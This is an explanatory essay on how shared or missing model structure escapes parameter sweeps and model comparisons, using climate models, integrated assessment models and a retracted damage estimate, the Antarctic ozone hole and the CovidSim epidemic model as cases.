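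In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method that automates much of this work and drops the quantities a model cannot match. They tested it on a version of CAM6, an American atmosphere model, in which a neural network calculates how cloud droplets turn into rain. None of the 100 runs with different parameter values matched both the global average of heat leaving the Earth and the average heat that clouds trap.

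To find such conflicts, the method takes measurements for separate latitude bands and identifies the two parameters that most affect each one. An emulator then finds the values of those parameters that agree with the measurement. If two measurements have no such values in common, the method records a conflict. It removes the measurement with the most conflicts and repeats the process until the rest are compatible.

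Yang and colleagues first tested the method on problems with known answers. They treated one of their own runs as the real world and used the method to recover its parameters from the other runs. In all ten trials, the range of values it kept included the true ones. With real observations, one round reduced the plausible region to about 0.3% of the original parameter space. After a second round, the two best runs had smaller band-by-band errors than the standard CAM6 on every climate variable the team compared.

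They also tried leaving out the heat trapped by clouds altogether. This made the simulated heat leaving the Earth more accurate but the trapped heat and rainfall less accurate, so the structural error remained in the model.

The method can also miss errors. Yang and colleagues distinguish "intrinsic" structural error, the model's real defect, from "detectable" structural error, which is large enough to stand out from the uncertainty in the emulator and the observations. In one case, a measurement over the Southern Ocean favoured higher values of a parameter and another favoured lower values. The two uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly, so the automated search accepted a value in the overlap and reported no error, although a modeller could see the conflict in the plots.

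In all of this work, comparison with measurements exposes the error. A sweep of a future policy cannot be compared with measurements until the policy has been in place for some time.

### Errors that many models share

Adding a second model structure to an ensemble helps only if it is accurate in places where the first has errors. *Understanding Perturbed Parameter Ensemble Sensitivities Using A Contrastive Learning Approach* (Fan, Gagne and colleagues, 2026) compares two parameter sweeps of CAM6 that differed only in how droplets form rain. One used the model's default formula, and the other used a neural network trained to imitate a much more detailed calculation. Both sweeps had 100 runs and used the same settings for 34 parameters, although one parameter had no effect in the neural-network sweep.

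Fan and colleagues trained another neural network to turn monthly maps of clouds and radiation into points in an abstract space. It learned to put consecutive months from the same run close together and to separate maps made with different rain schemes. A simple classifier could then identify the scheme more than 94% of the time. Even so, the two sweeps were generally closer to each other than either was to satellite observations. The sweep with the more detailed scheme was closer to the observations, but both were especially far off in March, April, September and October.

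These distances have no physical units and depend on the features the network learned, so they don't measure how serious the remaining errors are. But one would expect this result from models that share most of their code. Fan and colleagues trace part of the gap to deep tropical storms, and changing how rain forms in the models does not change how they represent those storms.

Models from different centres can also have much in common. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by the similarity of their simulated temperature or rainfall. Models with a shared history grouped together, whether they came from the same institution, used a version of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model.

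More recently, researchers traced the code ancestry of 167 models, including 114 that took part in CMIP, and found twelve main families. *Supplement for 'Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks'* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) lists 3 entries in CMIP3, 17 in CMIP5 and 32 in CMIP6 for the family labelled CCM. Some of these entries are just different configurations or resolutions of the same model.

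A short calculation shows how little such relatives may add. If n models have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then the average of the models is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. If r were 0.5, an invented figure, 32 models would be worth about 1.9 independent ones, and no number of further models with the same correlation could raise this to more than 2.

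Giving less weight to large families corrects for this double counting, but not for an error that all twelve families share, such as leaving out the same process. A rank histogram can reveal a shared error if it affects something measured, because the observations will then fall above or below every model.

Several trends since about 1980 look like such errors. The surfaces of the eastern tropical Pacific and parts of the Southern Ocean have cooled slightly, while most climate models simulate warming there. In dry regions on land, water vapour near the ground has hardly risen, although it rises clearly in the models. Natural climate swings can last for decades and may explain part of the ocean cooling. Another possible cause is meltwater from Antarctica, which cools the surrounding sea. Most of the models leave it out because they treat the ice sheet as fixed.

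If meltwater turns out to be important, it will be a missing mechanism that became visible only as the record grew longer. The CMIP ensembles had passed the 2013 team's test on the temperature trend from 1960 to 1999.

### The UK's 2009 projections

Shared errors matter most when analysts use the differences between models to estimate how wrong their own model is. Scientists at the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, did this for the country's 2009 climate projections, which gave planners probabilities of local changes in temperature and rainfall. They started from a large parameter sweep of HadSM3 and added a discrepancy term because the sweep could not cover structural error.

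No one can measure the discrepancy of a forecast for the 2080s, because there are no observations yet. The Met Office scientists instead used about a dozen models from other centres as substitutes for the real world. For each one, they looked for the variants of their own model, HadSM3, that matched it best. They treated the remaining differences, including those in the simulated future, as examples of how far even a well-tuned HadSM3 might be from reality.

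Suppose, with invented numbers, that three other models warm by 0.4 °C more, 0.2 °C less and 0.7 °C more than the variants that match them best. The analyst would raise the projected warming by the average difference, 0.3 °C, and widen the range to allow for the disagreement. Now suppose that all four models lack a process that will add another 1 °C. The three differences would not change, so neither would the discrepancy term calculated from them.

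Roman Frigg and Leonard Smith, who also proposed the hawkmoth effect, made this objection with the climate scientist David Stainforth. Today's models are limited in similar ways by their resolution and by what scientists know about the processes involved, so the differences between models do not show how far they all are from the truth. The three researchers think planners should not rely on the detailed probabilities.

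The developers of the projections had acknowledged that their method leaves out errors common to all the models. One can argue in its defence that allowing for some structural error is better than allowing for none, and that other models are the best available evidence about structural error in a future climate. Peatier and colleagues note that any such discrepancy estimate has to assume that the model is informative about the real climate.

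The 2013 comparison gives the Met Office's method some support. If observations are about as far from the CMIP models as those models are from each other, another model is a reasonable substitute for reality. But the team found this for averages of the present climate, which modellers can use to check and tune their models. That result gives little reason to expect the same in the 2080s, when processes that hardly matter today may have become important. The objection about shared error is therefore stronger for the later decades, although it doesn't show how large that error is.

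### Climates outside the modern record

All these comparisons can reveal a missing process only if it has already affected something people have measured. Simulating climates of the distant past is one way to test models under a wider range of conditions. By 2013, researchers had done this with ensembles for one climate change, the difference between today and the Last Glacial Maximum, when ice sheets were at their largest about 20,000 years ago. The CMIP3 models passed this test too, and the single-model ensembles generally did worse. Unlike the test on the present climate, this test gave no sign that the multi-model ensemble was too wide.

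The ice age is a harder test in one respect, because modellers tune their models mainly to the modern climate. However, it was colder than today, so the rank histograms for both periods could be flat even if every model lacked a mechanism that takes effect only when the world is several degrees warmer.

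## Comparisons of integrated assessment models

Economists who model climate policy can check much less of their work against observations than climate scientists can, because no modern economy has experienced three or four degrees of warming. Many instead judge a forecast's uncertainty by comparing models. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compared six models and concluded that uncertainty about parameters is more important than uncertainty about structure. If this were true in general, stress tests that vary only parameters would miss little.

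### From emissions to economic loss

An integrated assessment model joins the economy, energy use and the climate in one calculation. Population and productivity determine how much the world produces, and production burns fuel that emits carbon dioxide. The model then calculates how much of the gas stays in the air, how much heat it traps and how far temperatures rise. In models that include climate damage, a damage function converts the warming into an economic loss, which reduces output. The calculation then moves to the next period. DICE, Nordhaus's model, treats the world as a single economy and has only 25 dynamic equations.

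The damage function is often a quadratic, such as

loss (% of income) = 0.32 × (warming in °C)²

The percentage loss is 0.32 times the square of warming in °C, which gives 2% at 2.5 °C and 8% at 5 °C. This function comes from a model called MERGE, where it covers harm that markets don't price, such as damage to ecosystems. MERGE's developers obtained the 0.32 from one assumed point, a 2% loss at 2.5 °C. In *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues quote the developers as saying they chose a quadratic because a single point is enough to calibrate it.

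In a model that calculates the percentage loss of income as 0.32 times the square of warming in °C, analysts who doubt the coefficient can vary it from 0.16 to 0.64. The loss at 5 °C then ranges from 4% to 16%, but doubling the warming still quadruples the loss in every run. The model would need a different equation to represent a collapse that starts at 4 °C and suddenly destroys a fifth of income.

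### Six models and a million draws

The six models differ greatly in size. IGSM, built at MIT, links a 16-region economic model to a full simulation of the climate, which makes it too slow to run a million times. Gillingham and colleagues therefore used a shortcut similar to the emulators that climate scientists use.

They chose three parameters that every model could vary: population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity. They planned to run each model with every combination of five values per parameter, or 125 runs per model. For population growth, the five values were the modellers' own forecast and that forecast plus or minus 0.5 and 1 percentage points a year. They fitted a response surface to each model's results, which is an equation that predicts the output from the three parameters, their squares and their products. For warming by 2100, these equations explained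 more than 99.5% of the variation between runs.

Gillingham and colleagues then needed a probability for each parameter value. They based the probabilities for population on published projections and those for climate sensitivity on a published estimate. For economic growth, they surveyed experts, 13 of whom gave complete answers. Finally, they drew a million combinations of the three parameters and ran them through the fitted equations.

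The shortcut worked well except for economic damages. FUND, one of the smaller models, was fast enough to run a million times directly, and the fitted equations reproduced its averages to within 0.3% and its standard deviations to within 1.2%. For economic damages, the errors were 7% for the average and 44% for the standard deviation.

The grid was also too narrow for economic growth, with about 17% of the draws above its highest value. In DICE, the fitted equation remained reliable for some way beyond the grid and then predicted too much warming. At very high growth rates, DICE's fossil fuels run out, so further growth adds little to emissions. The fitted equation did not capture this dormant mechanism because fuel exhaustion had hardly any effect within the grid.

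Averaged over the six models, median warming by 2100 is 3.8 °C. The models' mean forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.26 °C, and the total standard deviation, including the effect of the parameters, is 0.95 °C. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so the parameters alone account for

√(0.95² − 0.26²) ≈ 0.91 °C

Analysts commonly look only at the models' central forecasts, but the six here capture about a quarter of the total spread. They would lose very little of it by ignoring the differences between models instead. Gillingham and colleagues warn against relying on central forecasts alone, and their results for warming clearly support the warning.

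The results are different for the social cost of carbon, which is the value today of all the future damage caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to decide how much a cut in emissions is worth. It depends heavily on the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later damage. At 3% a year, $100 of damage in 80 years counts as about $9 today. At 4.5%, roughly the average rate in these models, it counts as $3.

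Only three of the models calculate the social cost of carbon. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the median is about $18 in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND, in 2005 dollars. DICE and WITCH use similar quadratic damage functions, while FUND uses a different form that gives much lower damages. In the sweep of FUND, only about one draw in a thousand exceeded $15. An analyst with only FUND would consider WITCH's median almost impossible, although the poor fit for damages makes the exact odds unreliable.

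Gillingham and colleagues report how much of the uncertainty in each outcome comes from differences between models. Their table is headed as fractions of "uncertainty (variance)", but according to its footnote the figures are ratios of standard deviations, so squaring them gives the shares of variance.

| Outcome | Standard deviation of model means ÷ total standard deviation | Squared: share of variance |
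|---|---|---|
| Output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Heat trapped by greenhouse gases, 2100 | 0.15 | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, 2100 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Warming, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Population, 2100 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Economic damages, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

Unlike ratios of standard deviations, shares of variance add up to 100%. Gillingham and colleagues write that model differences make up about a quarter of the uncertainty in warming and parameters the rest, but that quarter is a ratio of standard deviations. Measured by variance, model differences account for 7% and parameters for 93%, which supports their conclusion even more strongly. For the social cost of carbon, differences between models still account for most of the variance.

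### How much structure the comparison covers

The study's design made some of these shares small. The models represent technology so differently that they had no productivity parameter in common. The modellers instead adjusted their own settings until growth in output per person covered an agreed range, which removed most of the disagreement about output in advance. The central forecasts of warming are also less independent than they look. Gillingham and colleagues suspect they are so similar because modellers had taken part in earlier comparisons and may have revised their models to agree.

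Some structural differences are counted as parametric. One extra degree of climate sensitivity adds about 0.4 °C to warming by 2100 in the least responsive model and nearly 1 °C in the most responsive. Two models with these responses and the same central forecast of 4 °C would give 5.2 °C and 7 °C if climate sensitivity were three degrees higher than expected. Hardly any of that gap would appear in the table, because the calculation compares only the models' averages. The gap does appear in the extremes, which matter most for a stress test. The hottest 0.1% of draws are above 6.2 °C in WITCH, but above 8.5 °C in DICE and MERGE.

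Six models are also a small sample of the possible structures, and they are not fully independent, because DICE, MERGE and WITCH all use the same basic theory of economic growth. Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that their set "by no means spans the space of methods", and they list errors in scientific theory among the uncertainties they did not measure.

The 64% figure for the social cost of carbon, by contrast, may overstate the effect of model structure. The comparison did not vary the damage functions, because half of the models had none. Some of the gap between FUND and the other two models might therefore come from different coefficients, which a parameter sweep could have covered.

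A mechanism that all six models lack would not appear in any of these figures, just as the Met Office's discrepancy term did not include errors common to all the climate models. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that, for most outcomes, these three parameters matter more than the differences among these six models. It can't support the general claim that structure matters less than parameters.

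### Adding climate tipping points

Measuring how much a missing mechanism matters requires adding it to a model. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) did this in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* for tipping points, where a small disturbance can push a large part of the climate system into a different state. They found 52 papers that had put at least one tipping point into an economic model, many of them crudely, for example by assuming an arbitrary drop in world income. Dietz and colleagues selected the more realistic versions and combined eight tipping points in a single model.

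Each tipping point acts through variables the model already has. Thawing permafrost releases carbon dioxide and methane, which add to emissions from fuel. Disintegrating ice sheets in Greenland and West Antarctica raise the sea level, and a more variable Indian monsoon reduces India's income through floods and droughts.

Dietz and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with and without the tipping points. Including them raised the average social cost of carbon by 24.5%, from $52.03 to $64.80. More runs without the tipping points would have left the estimate near $52. Frozen methane under the ocean floor alone raised the cost by 13.1%, and permafrost alone raised it by 8.4%. The median increase from all the tipping points was 18.8%, but in the most extreme 0.5% of runs it was more than 132%. When they also varied the emissions scenarios and the economic assumptions, the average increase was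 42.8%, and the cost at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

An increase of a quarter is small compared with the ninefold gap between the medians of DICE and FUND. But the size of the increase depends on how much of each mechanism the modellers included. Dieback of the Amazon rainforest adds only 0.1%, because the only harm the model counts is from the carbon released, which equals about five years of current fossil-fuel and industrial emissions.

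In Dietz and colleagues' model, a slowdown of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north lowers the cost by 1.4%, because it reduces warming in north-western Europe. Keen and colleagues object that research predicts a catastrophic fall in food production if these currents collapse. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the slowdown's effects on rain, wind and marine life. Modellers who include only one consequence of a mechanism can get even the direction of its effect wrong.

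Keen and colleagues also find it inconceivable that tipping points would reduce consumption by only 1.4% in a world 6 °C warmer, a climate the Earth last had about 40 million years ago. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022) respond in *Reply to Keen et al* that the 1.4% is only the extra loss from tipping points, and that the total loss from climate change is much larger. They agree that their figures are "probable underestimates", since they had to leave out some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm. The clarification is fair, but with so much left out, 1.4% is still not a good estimate of the extra loss.

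Another structural choice, whether losses from warming are temporary or permanent, has a far larger effect. Suppose that warming costs 1% of income every year for 50 years. At the end, income is 1% lower than it would have been without warming if each loss affects only that year's income, but about 39% lower (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if each loss permanently lowers the base from which the economy grows. Dietz and colleagues turned this choice into a parameter and set it halfway between the two cases. With permanent losses only, the social cost of carbon rose to thousands of dollars. They say that the latest evidence doesn't support that extreme, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the time economies take to recover.

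### A retracted estimate in central banks' scenarios

In April 2024, *Nature* published an influential estimate of the economic damage from climate change, based on partly lasting losses. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) used historical data to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) lists the study's use of data for regions within countries among its innovations. Kotz and his co-authors estimated that climate change would make world income 19% lower by 2050 than it would otherwise be, according to Fergana's *Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts*.

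The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, used this work for its next set of climate scenarios, called Phase V. Central banks use these scenarios to test whether banks and insurers could withstand climate change and climate policy. The old damage function used only average temperature. The new one added temperature variability and three measures of rainfall, and let a shock affect output for up to ten years (NGFS, 2024).

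With the new function, estimated losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. The NGFS attributed most of the increase to the lasting effect of shocks. World Commerce Review's *Understanding the economic losses from climate change* defends the choice, arguing that a stress test needs severe but plausible losses.

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. In one, researchers at Stanford University showed that errors in the data for Uzbekistan had greatly inflated the worldwide estimate. The other, *Matters Arising: Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, corrected for the correlation between neighbouring regions, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent regions would. After this correction, the results were no longer statistically significant.

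Kotz and his co-authors revised their data and method, but *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction. They retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025) and said they would submit a new version for peer review. The revision widened the range of losses by mid-century from 11–29% to 6–31%, according to the journal's retraction note, as quoted by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2025). Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* puts the revised central estimate at 17%.

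When the critiques appeared, the NGFS told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". This was reasonable for the central estimate, which fell by only two percentage points, but the lower end of the range had dropped by almost half. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) asked users to take the retraction into account when interpreting Phase V and promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. It left the Phase V figures in place. Its short-term scenarios do not use the paper, and neither do the long-term results that cover only the cost of moving away from fossil fuels.

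The retraction may affect stress tests less than headlines implied. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists six authorities that have used NGFS scenarios in stress tests, including the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, and all six used earlier phases. Other authorities may have adopted Phase V since.

The episode also shows that a comparison of models can miss an error in a component they share. The affected Phase V results come from two quite different models, REMIND-MAgPIE and NiGEM, but both used the damage function from Kotz and his co-authors. Comparing the two, or running more scenarios through either, would not have exposed the problem with the Uzbekistan data. The critics found it by checking the data behind the function.

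Even with correct data, the estimates would have left out some mechanisms. An estimate based on past weather can't include the effects of a mechanism that was dormant during that period. The NGFS had also warned that its scenarios leave out tipping points, migration and long-term adaptation. Adaptation would reduce the losses, while tipping points and migration would probably increase them, so the list alone doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

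### The case for and against simple models

The economist Robert Pindyck made the best-known case against integrated assessment models in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He considers them close to useless for judging policy. He argues that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, although these greatly affect the results, and that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data. He also argues that the models can't show the likelihood of a climate catastrophe, the most important factor in the social cost of carbon, and that their precise results create a false impression of knowledge.

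The MERGE function, with its one assumed point, fits his description well. Since then, economists have based more damage functions on data, including those of Kotz and colleagues and the country-level functions used by Dietz and colleagues. These functions partly answer the objection for the modest warming that economies have already experienced, but they help much less with catastrophes, which are outside the data.

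Modellers claim less for their work than Pindyck's criticism might suggest. Gillingham and colleagues describe integrated assessment models as a first approximation, meant to represent all the main parts of the problem at once with reasonable accuracy. A simple model is also easy for others to check and extend. Dietz and colleagues, who published their own code, could combine eight tipping points because earlier modellers had written each one as equations. A government that rejects the models still has to decide how much a cut in emissions is worth, and it would make many of the same assumptions without having to state them.

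These are good reasons to use such models to compare assumptions, but they don't justify relying on a model to conclude that a policy is safe. If Dietz and colleagues are right that their figures are probably underestimates, a policy that does unacceptable damage in their model would probably do even more in reality. If a policy does little damage in the model, that could be because the model leaves out the harm.

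## Past failures: the ozone hole, an epidemic model and groundwater models

After a forecast fails, investigators can ask what the model lacked and whether a wider parameter sweep or more models would have exposed the gap. The answers differ across three well-documented cases. Models of the ozone layer lacked a group of chemical reactions, so no parameter sweep could have predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. An epidemic model underestimated Covid-19 deaths in the UK, probably more because of its settings than its structure. Groundwater specialists often disagree about the structure of a single site, and new data have repeatedly proved the accepted interpretation wrong.

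### Forecasts of ozone loss before 1985

About 90% of the atmosphere's ozone lies in the stratosphere, which begins 12 to 15 km above the ground and ends at about 50 km. It absorbs ultraviolet light that can harm people, animals and plants. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

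chlorine + ozone → chlorine monoxide + oxygen

chlorine monoxide + a single oxygen atom → chlorine + oxygen

The second step frees the chlorine atom to attack more ozone. Rowland (1991), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, estimates that an average chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it returns to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

At any moment, however, most of the chlorine is in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. Forecasts of ozone loss therefore depended on how fast chlorine moves between its harmful and harmless forms, and chemists kept revising the reaction rates. In 1976, the US National Research Council estimated the eventual loss at 7.5%. Three years later, one of its panels raised this to 16.5% and expected half of the loss within 30 years. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982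 and to 2–4% in 1984. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that a British government review considered such estimates of doubtful significance because scientists understood so little about ozone depletion.

Calculations for high-flying aircraft were even less stable. In 1975, they predicted that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners would destroy a substantial amount of ozone. For a short time around 1980, they predicted that a large fleet of Concorde-type aircraft would slightly increase ozone. By 1990, the predicted losses were again close to those of 1975.

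An assessment filed in 1981 with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) forecast no significant change in ozone from CFCs until after 2000. Three groups of statisticians had looked for a trend in ozone between 1970 and 1979, and each found a slight increase that was smaller than its margin of error.

The models behind the estimates of 2% to 16.5% considered only reactions between gases, so the range did not cover the uncertainty from leaving out other kinds of reactions. In such models, chlorine does most of its damage about 40 km up, while most of the ozone lies between 10 and 30 km, so the predicted losses were small. The models also gave no reason to expect anything unusual over Antarctica.

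### Measurements at Halley Bay

Scientists at Halley Bay, a British station on the Antarctic coast, had measured ozone since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Their instrument compared two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly than the other. They reported the total ozone overhead in Dobson units. At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, 300 units would form a layer 3 mm thick.

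In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported large ozone losses over the station every spring. According to Rowland, the October average fell from about 310 units in the decade after 1957 to less than 200 in 1984, a loss of more than a third. By the end of the 1980s it was as low as 160. Satellite measurements soon confirmed the loss and showed that it covered roughly the whole continent.

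Worldwide totals would have made the loss look much milder. The area of heavy loss covers about one-fifteenth of the Earth's surface, so losing half the ozone there removes only about 3% of the world's ozone. That is no more than the eventual global loss the National Academy had predicted in 1984. Anyone who compared only the totals might have concluded that the models had predicted the right amount of loss but the wrong date.

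The models also affected how scientists analysed their measurements. Because gas-phase chemistry implied similar ozone losses in every season, statisticians gave most weight to summer readings, which vary less from year to year. When researchers later examined each month separately, they found significant winter losses at northern latitudes as well. Arosa in Switzerland has almost continuous records since 1931. Losses there after 1970 were largest from November to March, so the earlier analyses had given least weight to the months with the clearest evidence against the models.

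### How chlorine on cloud particles destroys ozone

Farman and his co-authors suspected CFCs, but known gas reactions were far too slow to explain the loss. A year later, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues (1986), in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed that the missing reactions take place on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds. With a later addition, the explanation has five steps:

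1. In the polar night, strong winds circle Antarctica and largely isolate the air above it. The air cools to about −78 °C, and particles of nitric acid and water form. Ice forms when it is another five or six degrees colder.
2. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which hardly react at all as gases, react quickly on the surface of the particles. They produce nitric acid and chlorine gas, whose molecules are pairs of chlorine atoms.
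3. The nitric acid stays in the particles. This removes the nitrogen oxides that would normally turn active chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.
4. When the sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into single atoms. These attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide.
5. Single oxygen atoms are scarce in the weak spring light, so the usual second step can't free the chlorine again. Instead, two chlorine monoxide molecules join together. Sunlight breaks up the pair, and both chlorine atoms go on to attack more ozone.

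The losses stop as the air warms. In November, the ring of winds breaks up and ozone-rich air flows in from lower latitudes.

The fifth step came from Luisa and Mario Molina in 1987. Solomon and colleagues had relied on a different reaction of chlorine monoxide, which destroys too little ozone early in the spring to match the observations. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Solomon, 1999) attributes about 75% of the ozone hole to the Molinas' cycle and about 20% to reactions involving bromine. The first model to include the clouds therefore lacked the process that causes most of the ozone loss.

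A wider parameter sweep of the older models would not have predicted the hole. Rowland notes that even after the hole was discovered, modellers could not reproduce it with gas reactions alone. A sweep could have imitated it only by giving the gas reaction between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate an enormous rate, and chemists knew that the real rate was close to zero. Running more gas-phase models would not have helped, because they all left out the same process, much like climate models with shared errors.

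Older ozone records contained little evidence of the mechanism because it had been largely inactive. The clouds already existed, and the explorer Robert Falcon Scott described one in his diary in 1911. But total chlorine in the stratosphere stayed below 1.3 parts per billion until the early 1970s. By 1987, chlorine monoxide alone reached that level in parts of the Antarctic stratosphere.

### Earlier warnings

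Chemists had considered surface reactions before the discovery of the ozone hole. Laboratory experiments had shown that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react rapidly on several supposedly inert surfaces. In 1984, researchers added such reactions to atmospheric models and found that estimates of future ozone loss could rise greatly. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, Rowland cites a paper that he and H. Sato gave that year at a meeting in Feldafing, Germany, and their later article on the reaction of chlorine nitrate with water.

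Most experts discounted the idea because they believed the reactions would be too slow in the real stratosphere. A chapter from the National Academies Press gives two of their reasons. They thought the main surfaces available were sulphuric acid particles, on which little reaction seemed to occur, and they thought two gas molecules would have to strike a surface at the same moment.

The disagreement depended on one number, the share of collisions with a surface that lead to a reaction. Researchers usually assumed this share was between one in a million and one in 100,000. Later experiments on ice found values between one in 100 and one in 10, at least a thousand times higher.

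Once a model contained the surface reactions, their speed was a parameter, so a parameter sweep up to one in 10 would probably have shown large ozone losses. But that range was far wider than most experts considered reasonable, and the 1984 results do not seem to have drawn attention to Antarctica.

Measurements of nitrogen dioxide also provided a clue. In the late 1970s, the atmospheric scientist John Noxon found that levels of the gas dropped abruptly towards the poles. No one could explain this "cliff", and a 1985 international assessment listed it among the challenges to current understanding. Scientists now know that the same chemistry causes both the cliff and the ozone hole. Solomon thinks they might have predicted the hole before anyone observed it if they had understood the cliff better in the early 1980s.

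So the mechanism was not an unknown unknown to everyone. A few chemists had described part of it, and a measurement pointed to another part. If the assessment panels had asked those chemists which omitted process could do the most harm, they might have learned of it in time. But they would also have heard ideas that turned out to be wrong, with no easy way to tell which of the suggestions belonged in the models.

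### The 1987 flights

Even after 1985, chlorine on cloud particles was only one of several explanations for the hole. One alternative was that sunlight warmed the polar air in spring and made it rise, bringing up air low in ozone. Another was that the strong solar activity of the early 1980s had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Each of these explanations could account for low ozone in spring, so more ozone readings from Halley Bay would not have shown which was correct.

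The explanations had different implications for other quantities. If rising air were the cause, gases from below would also be moving upwards, but measurements of several long-lived gases showed that the air was sinking. The solar explanation required unusually high levels of nitrogen oxides, but researchers found unusually low levels. Only the chlorine explanation required both low nitrogen oxides and a very high level of chlorine monoxide.

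In 1987, two research aircraft flew over Antarctica from Punta Arenas in Chile to test this. One of them, an ER-2, carried instruments to about 20 km. As it flew south in mid-September and entered the cold air around the pole, the concentration of chlorine monoxide rose steeply to about one part per billion, about 100 times the level expected from gas-phase chemistry. Microwave instruments on the ground at McMurdo, a US station in Antarctica, gave a similar result.

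Solomon reports that this much chlorine monoxide, with the bromine also present, would destroy nearly all the ozone at that height within about 40 to 60 days, which broadly agrees with balloon measurements. The high chlorine monoxide levels also occurred at the altitudes, between about 12 and 25 km, where the clouds formed and the ozone disappeared.

The flights were a strong test of the chlorine explanation because a measurement of a hundredth of a part per billion would have cast serious doubt on it.

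### CovidSim and deaths in the UK

The epidemic model CovidSim is a less clear case of a missing mechanism. Researchers at Imperial College London adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza. It simulates individuals who can infect each other at home, school, university or work, and through other contacts in their area. In March 2020, the team published Report 9, which used the model to compare combinations of social distancing, home isolation, household quarantine and closures of schools and universities. The report helped move UK policy towards suppressing the virus.

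Edeling and colleagues later tested how much CovidSim's predictions depend on its parameters. They counted 940 parameters, but many, such as those for vaccination, were not used in these simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, they included 60 in at least one set of test runs and chose the 19 that mattered most for the final sweep.

Even with only 19 parameters, testing every combination of a low and a high value for each would take 524,288 runs. Edeling and colleagues instead began with one value for each parameter and used an algorithm to add values where they affected the results most. This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

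Both scenarios include the same four measures, with settings from Report 9. In the first, each case infects an average of 2.4 people when no one is immune (an R0 of 2.4). Distancing and closures begin when more than 60 new patients a week need intensive care, and end when the number falls below 15. The second has an R0 of 2.6 and much higher thresholds of 400 and 300.

For the first scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths, and an updated version of the code gave 9,500. The average in the sweep was almost twice as high, and a few unlikely combinations of values led to five or six times as many deaths as in Report 9.

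Edeling and colleagues measured how much the model amplified uncertainty by comparing the ratio of standard deviation to mean for its parameters and its predicted deaths. The ratio averaged 0.195 for the parameters. For deaths, it was 0.61 in the first scenario and 0.39 in the second, so relative uncertainty roughly tripled in one and doubled in the other. The three most influential parameters were how much distancing reduced contacts, how quickly people with symptoms began to isolate, and how long an infected person takes to become infectious. Together they accounted for about half of the variance in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second.

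The sweep was useful even though the model's structure stayed the same. A minister who saw only one run of the second scenario might have expected the UK to reach 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other runs with the same measures reached that number in under 200 days.

Yet neither distribution matched the actual deaths well. The first scenario clearly predicted too few, and the second came closer. The simulated epidemic also took off too slowly in both scenarios, which suggests that the real one started earlier than the modellers assumed.

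### Wrong settings or a missing process

The mismatch could have come from the scenario settings, which Edeling and colleagues held fixed within each set of 3,000 runs. To test one possibility, they estimated the intensive-care thresholds for starting and ending the measures from UK hospital data, which gave 238 and 46. Another 3,000 runs with these thresholds gave similar results. They concluded that changing R0 and the state of the epidemic at the start would do more to correct the error.

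In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues had already found that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well with an R0 of about 3.5. That is well above the 2.4 and 2.6 used in the two scenarios, but using it requires no new equation. A sweep that also varied R0 over a wide enough range could have included the real outcome.

CovidSim's structure also had gaps. It did not explicitly represent infections in hospitals and care homes, which were a significant part of the UK epidemic. Edeling and colleagues say this may partly explain why its early forecasts were too low, but they did not test this by adding those places to the model. They also list face masks and contact tracing as missing processes, but both reduce infections, so leaving them out can't explain why the model predicted too few deaths.

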